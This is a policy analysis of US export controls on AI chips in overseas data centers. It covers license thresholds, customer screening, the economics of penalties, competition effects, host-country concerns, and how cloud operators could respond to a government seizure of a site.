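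The threshold is a total TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s, the number in 95 eight-chip servers. Renting them for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $16.6 million.

That is far too few chips to train a leading model in 2026, but enough to train a respectable one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A customer just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months (2,800,000 chip-hours ÷ 760 chips ≈ 3,700 hours).

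Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites in Johor, the total is 1,000 chips and the operator needs a license, whereas if the sites aren't linked, each is under the threshold. This distinction makes sense for training, because chips at separate sites are hard to use together on one model, but much less sense for running a finished model, since separate sites can answer different users' questions. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of twenty unrelated operators, apparently without any of them needing a license.

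It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of an operator's Chinese customers together. Wiley describes it in terms of computing power for "an entity", and Morrison Foerster in terms of "companies". An operator with four Chinese customers, each renting 300 H100s, would be under the threshold if it applies to each customer, but well over it if it applies to their total. A cautious operator would use the total or ask BIS.

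The license requirement depends on knowledge, which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also infers awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Otherwise an operator could protect itself by never asking who its customers were, as the 2009 opinion more or less allowed. BIS now expects data centers to look into who owns their customers.

Data centers that were already supplying a significant volume to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that plans to buy more chips but fairly weak for one that has all it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so an operator might challenge them.

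BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it makes the operator responsible for knowing what a customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is, since the same H100s can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see what its customers were running.

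Some accounts of the rule, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it as treating remote access as an export. On its face, however, the rule does not cover chips that never left the United States, because they were never exported. An American cloud company could therefore deny a Chinese customer access to chips in Johor and serve it from Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap at least partly. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would treat some remote access as an export in itself. It went to the Senate, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending on December 4, 2026.

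### Screening an applicant

Suppose a company registered in Singapore eighteen months ago asks to rent 2,000 H100s for a year from an American operator in Johor. The company says it develops medical software.

The operator first checks the company's identity by looking at the corporate register, the directors, the bank account and the US blacklists. These checks are cheap and catch careless applicants, but a well-prepared front company will pass because its Singapore registration and bank account are real. Even simple name checks can fail. In a 2023 settlement with Microsoft, described below, the Treasury Department found that Microsoft's screening had missed blacklisted customers whose names were in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

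The operator then checks the customer's ultimate parent. A Singaporean company may belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which may belong to another in Hong Kong. The law firm Crowell advises tracing the owners of every customer, wherever it operates (Wise (2026), in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*). If one of the owners is registered in a jurisdiction that keeps its registers private, the operator can demand documents and refuse the customer if it doesn't get them. Some applicants will be hard to classify as Chinese or not. For example, a founder from Shenzhen can move the company's headquarters to Singapore and buy out its Chinese parent before applying. The company would then appear to need no license, though the same people would be doing the same work.

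Resellers make it harder for a cloud operator to screen customers. A reseller buys computing power in bulk and sells it on, so it knows the final customers but the operator may not. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, but an operator can't judge a customer it doesn't know about. The operator can require the reseller to identify every customer above a certain size, and it can check a few of them itself. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that foreign resellers did the same, but it had not finalized the proposal by the end of 2025.

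The operator can see how many chips a customer uses, the hours they run, their network traffic and the addresses from which people log in. Training usually keeps many chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic between them, while a service for the public tends to be busier by day than at night. A customer that said it was analyzing X-rays and then ran all 2,000 chips at full capacity for two months should expect the operator to ask why. But the operator can't tell what the work is about if the data is encrypted, and a customer can use a private network to disguise where people log in from. Working hours don't help distinguish users in China from those in Singapore or Malaysia, because all three countries share a time zone.

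The operator needs a contract that lets it act on its suspicions. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* recommends that customers certify, and periodically recertify, what they will not use the service for. It also recommends a right to audit customers and to end the contract if they break that promise. A dishonest customer will still sign, but a false certificate gives the operator grounds to cut the customer off and gives prosecutors evidence of deceit.

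An applicant refused by one cloud operator can try another. BIS's summary of the November rule requires due diligence but does not mention any duty to report a suspicious applicant, so the second operator has to vet the applicant without the first one's findings. For certain chips bound for China, however, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made exporters list any intended remote users in China and several other countries. A similar list of refused applicants would help both BIS and the next operator.

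### Chinese customers of American clouds

The largest rentals on record did not involve American operators. Introl reports that Tencent obtained 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company, in contracts worth $1.2 billion, and that INF Tech, another Chinese company, rented 2,300 through a data center in Indonesia. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

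American companies took Chinese customers too. In August 2024 Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organizations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon as the provider, though they went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s. The rental was legal, and Amazon said that it complied with US law. The Information reported the same year that Microsoft and Google offered Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, and that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was renting chips from Oracle in the United States.

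The amounts in the tenders are tiny, but public tenders come mostly from universities and state bodies, and private companies don't have to publish their cloud contracts. So the tenders can't show how much computing power American operators supplied to China's leading AI companies, and the operators haven't disclosed it. The tenders do show that a customer could reach an American cloud through an intermediary, the arrangement an operator would now find hardest to detect.

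### What a doubtful customer is worth

A cloud operator earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse. It also keeps the logs, contracts and bills that would prove a violation, and outside audits would only partly remove the advantage this gives it.

A simple test shows when refusing pays. An operator that cares only about money will accept a doubtful customer if the expected profit is greater than the expected penalty:

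profit > chance the customer is barred × chance of detection × cost if caught

The Singaporean applicant's 2,000 H100s would bring in $43.8 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. Assuming a 30 percent profit margin for illustration, the operator would make about $13.1 million. Greenberg Traurig puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a year's rent counts as the transaction's value, the maximum is $87.6 million.

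The table gives the chance of detection at which the operator would break even. The quarter-rent fine, the $500 million and the one-in-four chance are invented.

| Cost to the operator if caught | Amount | Break-even chance if the customer is certainly barred | Break-even chance if one such customer in four is barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil fine, twice the rent | $87.6 million | 15% | 60% |
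| Fine of a quarter of the rent | $11 million | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| The smaller fine, plus $500 million in other lost business | $511 million | 2.6% | 10% |

With the small fine, accepting the customer is profitable even if BIS catches the operator every time. The last column shows why doubtful customers are more tempting than obviously barred ones. Most doubtful customers turn out to be innocent, and the operator keeps their money.

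Refusing the applicant costs the operator less if other customers are waiting. If it can rent the 2,000 chips to them within two weeks, it loses only about $1.7 million in rent, and a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter it from accepting the applicant. A shortage of chips therefore makes operators more careful than a glut would.

The company may also have better incentives than its staff. A salesperson on a 1 percent commission would earn $438,000 from this contract and may have left by the time anyone investigates, so the people who approve customers should not report to the people who sell to them.

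### Penalties so far

The fines US authorities have imposed on cloud companies look more like the second row of the table than the first, but none was for renting AI chips to Chinese companies.

In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to the Treasury Department and BIS, most of it to the Treasury. It had sold software and related services to blacklisted companies and to customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Crimea, often through resellers that did not tell it who the final customers were. The Treasury's share was about a quarter of the $12 million in sales, and less than 1 percent of the legal maximum of $405 million. Microsoft had reported the violations itself, and the Treasury did not consider them egregious. But some employees in Russia had apparently evaded the company's own controls. After Microsoft rejected a customer linked to a blacklisted company, they arranged the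 customer's orders under a different name.

Amazon paid the Treasury $134,523 in 2020, mainly over its retail business. One failure was that its software did not recognize an address in "Krimea". Both penalties were small for companies of this size.

Authorities can impose much larger fines. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for supplying Huawei. The fine was heavy by BIS's standards, but it was only about 27 percent of the $1.1 billion in sales, so it did not clearly make those sales unprofitable.

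BIS has also been lenient with data centers. Its May 2026 guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using the chips they had, for the time being. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. This leniency avoids shutting down data centers that serve many innocent customers and encourages companies to report their own mistakes, but it also lowers the penalty other companies can expect for violations.

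### The example of the banks

Governments have used private companies as enforcers for decades. American banks must identify their customers, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury without telling the customer. Banks have a conflict of interest in this role because they profit from the accounts they are supposed to close.

These duties have produced a great deal of useful information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and 72 percent said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. There is much less evidence that the reports stop money laundering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds. Large fines haven't made every bank careful.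 TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

Banks also report too much. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. The group wants lighter reporting duties, and a report that gets no follow-up may still prove useful years later, but few people would defend such a low rate. The economist Előd Takáts argued that banks will report almost anything if regulators punish them for failing to file reports but not for filing useless ones, a problem he called "crying wolf".

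The same fear leads banks to turn away legitimate customers. The GAO estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. A business that handled a lot of cash could lose its account without having done anything wrong.

Cloud companies could easily repeat this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of an operator's 10,000 customers are fronts, and that its screening catches 90 percent of fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest customers. It will flag 9 fronts and about 500 honest customers. If it refuses everyone it flags, more than 98 percent of the refusals will be mistakes. In Malaysia and Singapore, many of the customers wrongly refused would probably be companies whose owners have Chinese names or relatives in China.

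Suppliers and lenders are already being cautious. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The site also relays reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. Some of the delayed or cancelled business is what BIS wanted to stop. The rest may be legitimate orders that nobody wants to approve until the rules are clearer.

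Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Revenue share is easy to check but is a poor measure of risk. A cloud company with $1 billion in revenue could meet the requirement while taking $490 million from Chinese customers, enough for them to rent about 22,000 H100s for a year.

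Cloud companies have one large advantage over banks. A bank has to look for small suspicious payments among millions, while a cloud operator mainly has to check customers who rent hundreds of chips, and it may have no more than a few hundred of those. A $50,000 investigation of a customer at the 760-chip threshold would cost 0.3 percent of that customer's annual rent. That would pay for someone to visit the office, telephone the investors and ask an engineer whether the medical software exists.

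### The operators' reply

Cloud companies can argue that the calculation above leaves out most of what they stand to lose, and that no sensible company would risk so much for $13 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They need Nvidia's next chips, and their business customers want a supplier that avoids bad publicity. Executives can also go to prison for deliberate violations.

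This argument is convincing for deliberate violations by a large company. In the third row of the table, $500 million of other business is at stake, so even a small chance of detection outweighs the profit. The argument is weaker for carelessness. The government also depends on these companies, and it kept buying from Microsoft after the 2023 email breach and the discovery of its engineers in China. An operator can reasonably expect to keep its contracts after an honest mistake, and poor screening is hard to distinguish from one from outside the company. A small cloud company with no federal contracts and plenty of empty servers has less to lose from either deliberate violations or carelessness.

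Operators also try to influence the rules they enforce, and they don't all want the same rules. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the Diffusion Rule would shift chips toward the largest American cloud companies operating abroad. Oracle, which had told investors in 2024 that losing TikTok's business would hurt its revenue and profits, publicly attacked the rule before it came out. Oracle may have been right about the rule's flaws, but BIS should consider who a cloud company's customers are when weighing its advice on customer screening.

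The operators' history suggests that concern for their reputation won't lead them to do more than the law requires. American clouds rented chips to Chinese companies while this was legal, although Washington's reasons for keeping those chips out of China were well known. Nobody should have expected them to enforce a policy that BIS had not yet put into a rule. BIS should expect the same now. A large operator will probably refuse a customer that clearly needs a license but accept one with 759 H100s.

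## Effects on competition and on importing countries

Screening customers, guarding servers and applying for licenses all cost money, and a large cloud company can spread much of that cost over more chips. A rule that favors American operators may therefore strengthen a few companies that are already very large.

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon received 29 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. The World Bank's *Compute* puts the United States' share of the world's cloud computing exports at 87 percent. Ownership of AI chips is harder to measure because, as the World Bank notes, companies keep the figures secret. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own more than half of the world's AI computing power.

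Competition authorities were worried about cloud computing before the November rule. In July 2025 an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 percent of British customers' cloud spending, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. The inquiry attributed the low switching rate to technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for rivals to compete. It recommended that the authority consider special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into their cloud businesses.

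The low switching rate matters for exported chips because an operator that reaches Johor first may keep its customers for years. A bank that builds its systems on Amazon's databases and login tools has to rewrite much of its software to leave. A customer training an AI model can move more easily, since code written for Nvidia's chips runs on any cloud that has them. But Google and Amazon also rent out chips of their own design, and a customer that adapts its code to those will find it harder to move.

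### Compliance cost per chip

The table compares two operators that must meet an audited security standard like the one in the Diffusion Rule. The figures are invented.

| Yearly cost | Large operator (400,000 chips, 25 sites) | Small operator (4,000 chips, one site) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, customer screening and outside assessor, $6 million per company | $6 million | $6 million |
| Extra guards, inspections and records, $1 million per site | $25 million | $1 million |
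| Counting and tracking, $20 per chip | $8 million | $80,000 |
| Total | $39 million | $7.08 million |
| Cost per chip | $98 | $1,770 |

A chip that rents for $2.50 an hour all year brings in $21,900. If 30 percent of that is profit before compliance costs, those costs take about 1.5 percent of the large operator's profit and 27 percent of the small one's. The real gap may be wider because, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out, the big cloud companies already had compliance departments and security procedures that made many of the requirements routine.

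Waiting for a license can cost even more than compliance. If the small operator waits 90 days for its 4,000 chips, it loses $21.6 million in rental income, three times its yearly compliance bill. It may not have paid for the chips yet, but it is already paying for the building and the loan. CSIS expected owners of empty data centers to lease them to a large American or allied cloud company that could fill them immediately.

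An American operator in the five countries avoids the wait and, under the November exclusion, most of the costs in the table. Adding an audited standard to the exclusion would make the chips safer but would burden small American clouds the most. BIS could reduce that burden by letting a landlord certify a building once for all its tenants. Ten small operators in one building would then share the cost of assessing its walls, guards and cameras, though each would still have to screen its own customers.

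### Objections to the January 2025 scheme

Oracle called the Diffusion Rule "by far history's worst government technology idea", according to the Carnegie Endowment. CSIS reports that Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, where the rule would have allowed it to keep no more than 7 percent of its computing power. If spending is a fair measure of computing power, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of computing power worldwide to stay within that limit (6.5 ÷ 0.07), far more than it had. The percentage limits would have left smaller American AI clouds even less room.

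Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in selling more chips, also lobbied against the rule. But the companies also argued on strategic grounds that countries facing limits would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Biden officials replied that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export. Chinese chips are still a poor substitute. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival Chinese chip about 55 to 75 percent below the H100's. Such chips may be good enough for a government that mainly wants to run models that are already trained, if Huawei can spare any for export.

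Foreign governments objected to how the rule ranked countries. It let 18 close allies buy chips freely but limited most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, enough for three typical data centers. The European Commission complained because only some EU member states could buy freely. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, note that the rule split the EU's internal market.

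Chips run by an approved American or allied cloud company didn't count toward a country's limit. A government that wanted more than 50,000 chips could therefore get them most easily by inviting in Microsoft or Google. Goujon and colleagues inferred that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

The large cloud companies stood to gain most, though Microsoft later asked the Trump administration to loosen the limits on countries such as Poland and India. CSIS expected Australia to benefit more than any other ally, because it had unrestricted access to chips, plenty of energy and about 3 gigawatts of planned data centers. The UAE also stood to gain, because it already needed licenses and the rule offered a clearer way to get chips. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most.

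The rule's approach also drew praise in the *Wall Street Journal* from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump.

### Who qualifies now

Small American companies fare better under the November exclusion than under the Diffusion Rule. CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, which specialize in renting out AI chips, have their headquarters in the United States and so appear to qualify just as Amazon does. Nebius, a similar company based in Amsterdam, does not, though under the Diffusion Rule it could have sought the same approval that was open to American companies. The exclusion may thus increase competition among American companies while reducing it overall.

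Local operators lose the most. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, needs a license to receive advanced chips in Singapore, and YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate with a $4.3 billion Nvidia partnership, needs one to receive them in Malaysia.

BIS has some reason to look closely at local sites. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in one of YTL's data centers in Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). BIS blacklisted Speedmatrix in November, along with Megaspeed and five related companies. But YTL was the landlord in that account, and an American landlord could have rented space to the same tenant.

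Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that the rule gives no specific reason, and suggests that the most likely one is a data center being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém. The license requirement covers far more than that project. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, writes that it could affect private data centers that Brazil encourages through its Redata program, as well as the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer.

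Basing the exclusion on ownership can produce odd results. Scala, a Brazilian data center company that has proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City", belonged to an American investment firm, DigitalBridge, which the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to buy in December 2025. If Scala bought chips itself, it could lose the exclusion through such a sale, even if its buildings, staff and customers stayed the same.

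Local companies can still rent data center space to American operators. Garcia Herrero estimates that colocation makes up 84 percent of data center capacity in Southeast Asia, so an American operator that expands there will often rent. But at an assumed rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, a landlord collects $2,250 a year for the space and cooling for one H100, which needs about 1.25 kilowatts. That is about a tenth of what the cloud operator collects for the chip. The operator has to buy the chip out of what remains after rent, but it also keeps the customers and gains experience running a large cluster.

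It isn't yet clear that American companies will fill the space. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the figure could reach 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. If those tenants leave and no one replaces them, the buildings will stand empty and American companies won't gain a monopoly.

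### What the importing countries have at stake

Malaysia approved data center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit, about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That was 35 percent of all the investment it approved, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). After the November rule, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

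The Malaysian government could do little to resist. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister told data center operators to comply while he asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules and the limits on serving third parties. Ang quotes a Thai vice minister who said that Thailand did not want to be a "hub for transshipment" and would scrutinize data centers more closely. A government that ignored violations would risk more than its data centers, because BIS has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, or downgrade their export-control status.

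On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted a US condition on where American companies may send chips they make in Malaysia, but refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was talking about chip factories rather than cloud companies, so he did not endorse American custody of data centers. But he was frank about Malaysia's bargaining position, saying it had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

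Importing countries also worry about being cut off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, to comply with new European Union sanctions on the company. India had imposed no such sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara sued.

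Governments also worry about their data, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. This legal power is very close to the one that lets BIS give orders to an American operator in Johor. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. The director said he could not, and added that it had never happened.

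Most customers in an importing country will lose fairly little. Computing power is highly tradable across borders, as the World Bank points out, so a Malaysian hospital can rent chips in Japan. It may also get a better service from Google than from a local startup. Malaysia as a whole may lose more, because it had hoped to build cloud companies of its own.

### Sovereign clouds

American companies have answered these fears with "sovereign" clouds, which give local people more control over data and operations. They have gone furthest in Europe:

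- **Amazon** opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. Companies registered in Germany run it with staff based in the EU, and Amazon says it could keep operating if it were cut off from the rest of the world.
- **Microsoft** promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to stop serving Europe. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could continue the service if it lost.
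- **Google** supplies its software to S3NS, a French company controlled by the defense group Thales. S3NS runs the cloud and holds the customer relationships.

Amazon owns its version, so an American court could give orders to the parent company. S3NS is better protected because a French company operates it, but it still needs Google's updates.

These offers conflict with operator custody, which the US government relies on to keep staff, keys and decisions in American hands. A sovereign cloud reassures the host country by taking them out of American control. The November exclusion sharpens the conflict. YTL would need a license to run Google's software on its own chips in Johor, as S3NS does in France, because it would be a Malaysian recipient. Malaysia can have Amazon's version of a sovereign cloud without a license.

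### Too important to punish

The best argument for concentration is that BIS's few inspectors can get to know five large operators much better than 200 small ones. Large companies also have better security teams, and the World Bank lists advanced cybersecurity among the benefits of their size. It also lists systemic risk among the harms. If three companies run most of the chips abroad, one mistake in their control software could expose far more chips than a break-in at a local data center.

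Concentration also weakens the threat of punishment, on which the case for custody rests. Revoking Microsoft's right to operate abroad would harm hospitals, ministries and probably American agencies that had done nothing wrong. Microsoft knows this, so the threat may not deter it much. Attorney General Eric Holder described the same problem in banking in 2013. He told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute.

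Suspending an operator is harder when few others could take over its customers. If BIS suspends one of three equal-sized operators, the other two must each grow by 50 percent to serve its customers, which could take years. If it suspends one of ten equal-sized operators, the other nine must each grow by only 11 percent, and some may already have that much spare capacity. Ten operators are still few enough to inspect. This is a good reason for BIS to keep smaller American clouds in the market and to let well-run companies from allied countries compete with them.

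BIS could also choose penalties it would be willing to impose. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had committed abuses that included opening accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size and kept the limit in place for seven years. BIS could similarly stop an operator from sending new chips abroad until it fixed its security. Existing customers would keep their service, but the operator would have to wait while its competitors installed the next generation of chips.

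## Seizure, legal orders and attack in the host country

BIS can stop an operator from expanding, but it can't keep local police out of a data center in Abu Dhabi or Johor. The host government controls the land under the data center, the electricity grid, the border and the courts. As far as is publicly known, no host government has seized an American cloud company's AI chips, so the best evidence about what would happen comes from the law, how the machines work and seizures in other industries.

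### From a court order to soldiers at the gate

A host government has several options short of seizure. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | Usual legal form | What the government gains | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for data or priority service | Court order, emergency law | Customers' records, or computing power ahead of other customers | Control of the site |
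| Pressure on staff | Visa checks, summonses, threats | Passwords or inside help | Control, at least on paper |
| Refusal to let equipment leave | Export ban, customs hold | Chips that stay even if the operator goes | Control until it leaves |
| State-appointed administrator | Court order, decree | Decisions about customers, staff and spending | Ownership |
| Outright seizure | Expropriation law, or none | The building and everything in it | A claim for compensation |

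Many governments have emergency powers to demand priority service. The US government, for example, can put its own orders ahead of other customers' under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Such a demand may also be worth more to the host than a seizure. A ministry that obtains 30 percent of a site with 16,000 H100s has 4,800 chips, and the operator's engineers keep them running with spare parts and current software. If the ministry seizes the whole site, it gets more chips but loses the engineers.

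A customs hold changes nothing on the day the government imposes it, so the operator notices only when it tries to leave. It must then abandon the chips or stay on the government's terms. A government takes control more openly when it appoints an administrator. In July 2023 Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under the "temporary management" of a state agency. Both companies kept their shares but lost any say in the businesses.

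### What the law gives back

International law allows a state to take foreign property on its territory, usually on the condition that the taking serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and comes with prompt, adequate and effective compensation. The United States writes these conditions into its investment treaties. A company that thinks its host government has broken them can take that government to arbitration if a treaty allows it.

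The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain and a free trade agreement with Singapore that contains similar protections, but it has no investment treaty in force with the UAE or Malaysia. Where there is no treaty, an American operator can sometimes gain protection by holding the site through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host, as Britain does with the UAE. The operator has to set up the subsidiary before the dispute begins.

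Arbitration is also slow. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007. A tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, and in 2025 the company was still trying to collect. An H100 that a government seized in 2026 would be obsolete by the end of a case like that.

The model treaty that the United States has used since 2012 lets a tribunal order a government to return seized property, but it also lets the government pay damages instead. Prompt payment might satisfy the operator's shareholders, but it would not keep the chips away from the parties that US export controls are meant to exclude.

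Washington can ask the host government for assurances in advance, which it enforces by withholding something else, such as future chips. A treaty could go further. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg, and under a 2017 agreement Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it without Estonia's permission, much as if the site were an embassy. If a similar treaty protected an American operator's data center, police who entered without permission would be breaching it, but the treaty could not physically stop them.

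### The operator's first day

BIS's withdrawn security standard required procedures against seizure but did not describe any. The main steps are fairly clear. Suppose police arrive at 2 a.m. at a foreign site with 16,000 H100s in 2,000 servers. The landlord's guards open the gate, the camera feeds cut out, and staff at an operations center in Seattle have to decide what is happening.

The operator should decide quickly whether to stop the site, and someone on duty should have the authority to do so without the chief executive's approval. A false alarm that stops the whole site for a day costs about $960,000 in rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the model weights on the site are worth $1 billion, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real seizure is above about one in a thousand. The operator can't undo the deletion of a customer's only copy of its data, so it needs copies in another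 country before it can delete data that quickly.

In the first few minutes of a seizure, the operator disables the accounts of everyone at the site and cancels the certificates that let the site's machines connect to its other data centers. This prevents the police from using a coerced technician's login to reach systems in Virginia. It doesn't lock them out of the servers at the site, since someone with physical possession can usually reset a local password.

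Overwriting 30 terabytes on a server's drives at 10 gigabytes a second takes 50 minutes. If the operator encrypted the drives from the start, it can instead destroy the encryption keys, each a few dozen bytes long, in seconds. The data remains on the drives, but nobody can read it. This works only if no other copy of the keys exists, for example on a backup drive in the manager's safe.

Weights in use are a separate problem, because the chips normally hold them unencrypted. A one-terabyte model fills the memory of 13 H100s. The operator has to stop the program, clear the memory and cut the power, after which the memory's contents fade quickly.

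The operator should cut the network last, because all of these commands travel over it. Disconnecting the site first would lock the operator out and leave the weights in memory. The host government may also cut the cables before the police arrive, so a careful operator would make the servers fetch new keys from abroad every hour or so and shut down if none came. An ordinary cable fault would then shut them down too, at $40,000 in lost rent for each hour. Letting the servers run longer without new keys would reduce these losses but give a thief more time.

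By the next morning the operator should be moving customers to other countries. It should also send BIS and Nvidia the serial numbers of the lost chips, so that Nvidia can refuse to repair them. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) recommends agreeing beforehand on who in government and industry may take such emergency steps, and transferring work to allied countries automatically. Agreeing beforehand seems right, because a company lawyer who has never seen the plan will want to read it during the emergency, which would delay the response.

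Local staff should have no part in any of this, because they may be facing armed men, and wiping evidence after a court order could put them in prison. They are safest if they can truthfully say that the keys are in another country. The operator also can't expect them to destroy the hardware, for the same reasons. Disabling 16,000 chips by hand would also take 267 hours of work, at one minute per chip.

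In a sovereign cloud with local keys and administrators, the operator has already handed over most of what it would want to withdraw.

If everything goes well, the weights and the customers' data are out of reach. The government still has 16,000 working chips.

### How useful the chips would be

An H100 can run without authorization from the cloud company. A government that seizes the chips can replace the drives, install free software and load one of the many capable models with published weights. Some large cloud companies build their own control hardware into their servers, so the government's engineers might have to move the boards, which hold eight chips each, into ordinary servers, a tedious job that a competent team could do.

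The host could most easily use seized chips to run models that are already trained. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a very large model in compressed form, and each server can work alone. Training a large model is harder because thousands of chips must exchange data at high speed, and someone has to rebuild the network settings and find the faults. The host could hire the site's former technicians or invite engineers from China, where companies have plenty of experience with Nvidia's chips. It could also sell the chips in China.

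Without spare parts, the chips would fail slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the chips or their memory. That rate equals about 9 percent of the chips a year, which overstates permanent failures because some of those chips would have worked again after a restart. Even at 9 percent a year with no replacements, about 12,000 of the 16,000 chips would still be running after three years. Existing firmware would also keep working without updates, though any security flaws would remain unfixed. Only an expiring on-chip license would stop the chips sooner.

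Technical obstacles would make a seizure less rewarding, but they probably wouldn't prevent it. The loss of future chips is a more serious deterrent. Egan reports that the May 2025 agreement with the UAE envisaged imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year. At that rate, a site with 16,000 chips holds less than two weeks' supply, and a government would have to be desperate or foolish to give up future imports for it. Sanctions on its banks and officials would be a further deterrent.

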